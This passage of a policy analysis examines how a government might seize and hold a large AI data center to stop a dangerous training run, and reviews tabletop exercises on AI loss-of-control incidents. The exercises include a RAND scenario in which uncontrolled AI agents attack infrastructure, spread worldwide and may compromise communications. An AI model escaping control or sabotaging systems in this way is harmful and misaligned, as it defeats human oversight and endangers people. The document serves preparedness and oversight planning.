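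Police have experience with the timing. In Operation Endgame, a campaign against malicious software, authorities took down 1,025 servers over four days in November 2025. SC Media's *Europol takes down more than 1,000 malicious servers in Operation Endgame* reported a team of more than 100 officers, and Eurojust counted 11 searches. A similar week of action that May took down more than 300 servers, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Europol aids fraud crackdown exposing €4m investment scam in 50 countries* (2026) lists authorities from Albania, Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Israel, Kosovo and North Macedonia as taking part in the November 2026 raids on the investment fraud network.

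These operations are weak evidence of what it would take to hold a data center this large. Abilene has about 100 times as many compute trays as Endgame had servers (1,025). Officers made only 11 searches, so they probably never touched most of those servers, which hosting companies or remote commands disabled instead. The countries involved had also been cooperating since 2022 against criminals whom none of them wanted to protect.

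Epoch AI's directory includes sites at Johor Bahru and Kempas in Malaysia. If the US asked Malaysia to hold either site, it would be asking the authorities to shut down a major investment. Carnegie Endowment (2022) summarized the positions of governments and companies on state takeovers of cloud providers. It found that some governments want the power to take control when national security is clearly at risk, while others would set very strict conditions because a takeover could damage confidence in their own cloud market. Nearly all oppose intervention by another government if it would expose sensitive data. Malaysia might therefore agree to stop the machines but refuse to let American agents near the storage.

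Officials would also need an accurate list of sites. Epoch AI's directory generally includes only sites expected to reach about 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI says smaller ones are harder to find. Even its figures for known sites change quickly. Its chart of November 6 gives Colossus 2 about 946 megawatts, but its directory lists 1,246, probably because more of the site has started up since. The difference is nearly the power of three Abilene buildings. The computing capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a plan based on Abilene would soon be out of date.

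The boundary of the Abilene site may become harder to draw. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft has arranged with Crusoe to use an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Officers would have to find out whether the two sites share fiber, power equipment or staff before switching anything off.

### Who guards the weights?

Anyone who controls the storage could copy the weights onto a pocket-sized drive and carry them out. A foreign intelligence service that had failed to get past the developer's security might have more success recruiting one of 200 newly assigned guards. Moving the machines by truck and storing them in evidence warehouses would create more opportunities for theft, which is another reason to leave them where they are.

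It is probably safest to leave the drives encrypted and switched off, and to keep the keys somewhere else. A court could divide the keys among the developer, the receiver and the government so that none of them could unlock the drives alone. Seals on the storage racks and searches at the exits would also help. But if investigators have already captured the keys as evidence, their agency can open the model too.

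The government might want to use the model for its own purposes, such as finding weaknesses in other countries' computers. It could also have a defensible reason to study the model. Officials and analysts in a RAND Corporation exercise about a rogue AI said it would be valuable to capture and analyze versions of the system. An agency that had built tools for that purpose might be reluctant to return its copy.

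US agencies already have a less intrusive way to examine new models. The Brennan Center describes an order by President Trump that lets developers voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of classified testing. Developers can negotiate the terms of that testing, whereas officials who seize a campus could have the weights without any agreement on how to use them.

Existing law gives the developer some protection. A warrant for evidence does not authorize an agency to use a seized model for its own work. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, but that law may not cover secret use inside one agency. A judge could fill the gap by forbidding anyone to run the model except in court-approved tests that the developer can observe. Enforcing the order would be harder, because the developer would have no way of knowing about a copy on a classified network,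 and if agents had full access for even an hour, the judge could not be sure that no copy existed.

### Costs, customers and handing back the site

Idle equipment would cost far more than the guards. If the owners expected to recover the campus's $31.2 billion cost over five years, each lost day would cost them about $17 million. That somewhat overstates the loss, because buildings last longer than chips. Two hundred guards, at an assumed $150,000 a year each including benefits, would cost about $82,000 a day. If a receiver kept the machines running at 70% of capacity, electricity at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour would add nearly $1 million a day.

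Carpathia's dispute over $9,000 a day led to months of litigation. In 1952, the steel companies waited about eight weeks for the Supreme Court's decision. Leaving Abilene idle for that long would cost nearly $1 billion. The owners would certainly demand compensation, citing the Supreme Court's coal mine decision.

Several other parties would also make claims, and the lenders would probably go to the judge within the first week. Crusoe expects rent, Oracle expects OpenAI to pay for computing, and the lenders expect interest. RCR Wireless reported that Crusoe and its partners had raised $11.6 billion for the expansion. If OpenAI stopped paying because it could not use the machines, the others could miss their own payments within a few months.

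The effect on customers would depend on what the machines were doing. Epoch AI notes that a large data center may not be devoted to a single training run, so the same campus could be training one model while using another to answer questions. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that federal agencies are rapidly building AI into their work and that interruptions at data centers can put vital national functions at risk. If officials closed all of Abilene to stop one training run, they could also cut off another agency that relied on it.

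The campus's layout might allow a partial shutdown. If the run used only three buildings, officials could shut those down and let the other five keep serving customers under supervision. The developer could still try to restart the run on the processors in those five, so someone would need to watch the job scheduler.

Before returning the site, the court would set conditions, such as deleting a particular checkpoint or allowing inspectors to visit. The owner and the government would then compare the equipment with the inventory from the day of the seizure, and the receiver would hand over the accounts and passwords. A careful owner would also reinstall the software that controls each tray, because anyone with months of access could have altered it. Staff would restart the buildings a few at a time, coordinating with the grid operator and the on-site gas plant, since neither could easily supply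 several hundred extra megawatts without notice.

The conditions for returning the seized equipment could be the most contentious part. If officials seized the site because they thought a training run was dangerous, returning the machines and checkpoints would let the developer continue it. Courts can hold property during a case but are poorly equipped to supervise an AI laboratory for years afterward. A successful seizure would only delay the run unless legislators had decided what the developer was allowed to train by the time the equipment was returned.

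### What have officials rehearsed?

Officials have practiced discussing an AI emergency, but no published exercise appears to have tested seizing a large AI site. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes the closest exercise, held in four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior advisers to the president. They first heard about a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and spreading worldwide.

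The right response depended heavily on who was behind the attack. Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but wanted China's help if it was a rogue AI. Isolating data centers that might be compromised was one of the few "no-regret" options, meaning steps they considered worth taking in either case. That supports planning for network isolation, though the no-regret options did not include seizing the machines.

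Participants doubted that the government could shut down robots, vehicles and other connected machinery on a wide scale. They wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Many pointed out that AI expertise was concentrated in private companies. In one session, participants warned that the AI might have compromised ordinary communications, which would seriously hamper teams trying to act at several campuses on a single signal.

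Some participants in every session also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefense during the crisis. This could conflict with closing data centers, because the work would need the same kinds of processors and perhaps the same buildings. An official deciding whether to seize Abilene would have to consider what else the government might want to run there soon afterward.

The sessions are better evidence of what informed people would want than of what agencies can do, because no participant had to get a judge's signature, find a rack or keep a pump running. Smith and colleagues' figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

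Other studies have focused on the decision to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It recommends that developers regularly practice escalating warnings, and that governments track computing resources and do more to protect model weights. Tracking computing resources would help a search team because it could show officials which buildings a developer was using.

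*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Participants spent time debating whether this met the threshold for a national crisis, and they depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. The scenario then added a rival model with similar abilities that anyone could download, which left officials without the leverage they had over the first developer. Seizing a data center would likewise give officials little control over a model whose weights were already public.

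The US cybersecurity agency held an earlier exercise in June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts. Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes how participants simulated a security incident involving an AI system and worked on how companies and the government should share information. Such sharing, done well, would help officials decide whether to act, but it would not prepare anyone to enter a data center.

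Researchers have noticed the gap. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used loss of control as one of three scenarios for judging how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has authority to act. Gruetzemacher (2026) observed that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing the system, neutralizing the threat and preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand.

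China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, and that the authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

A developer could lend one building, rather than a whole campus, for a practical drill before its racks entered service, so no customer would lose service. Officers, carriers and technicians could try to isolate the building, shut it down and hand it back. They would learn how long each step takes and which connections they had missed.
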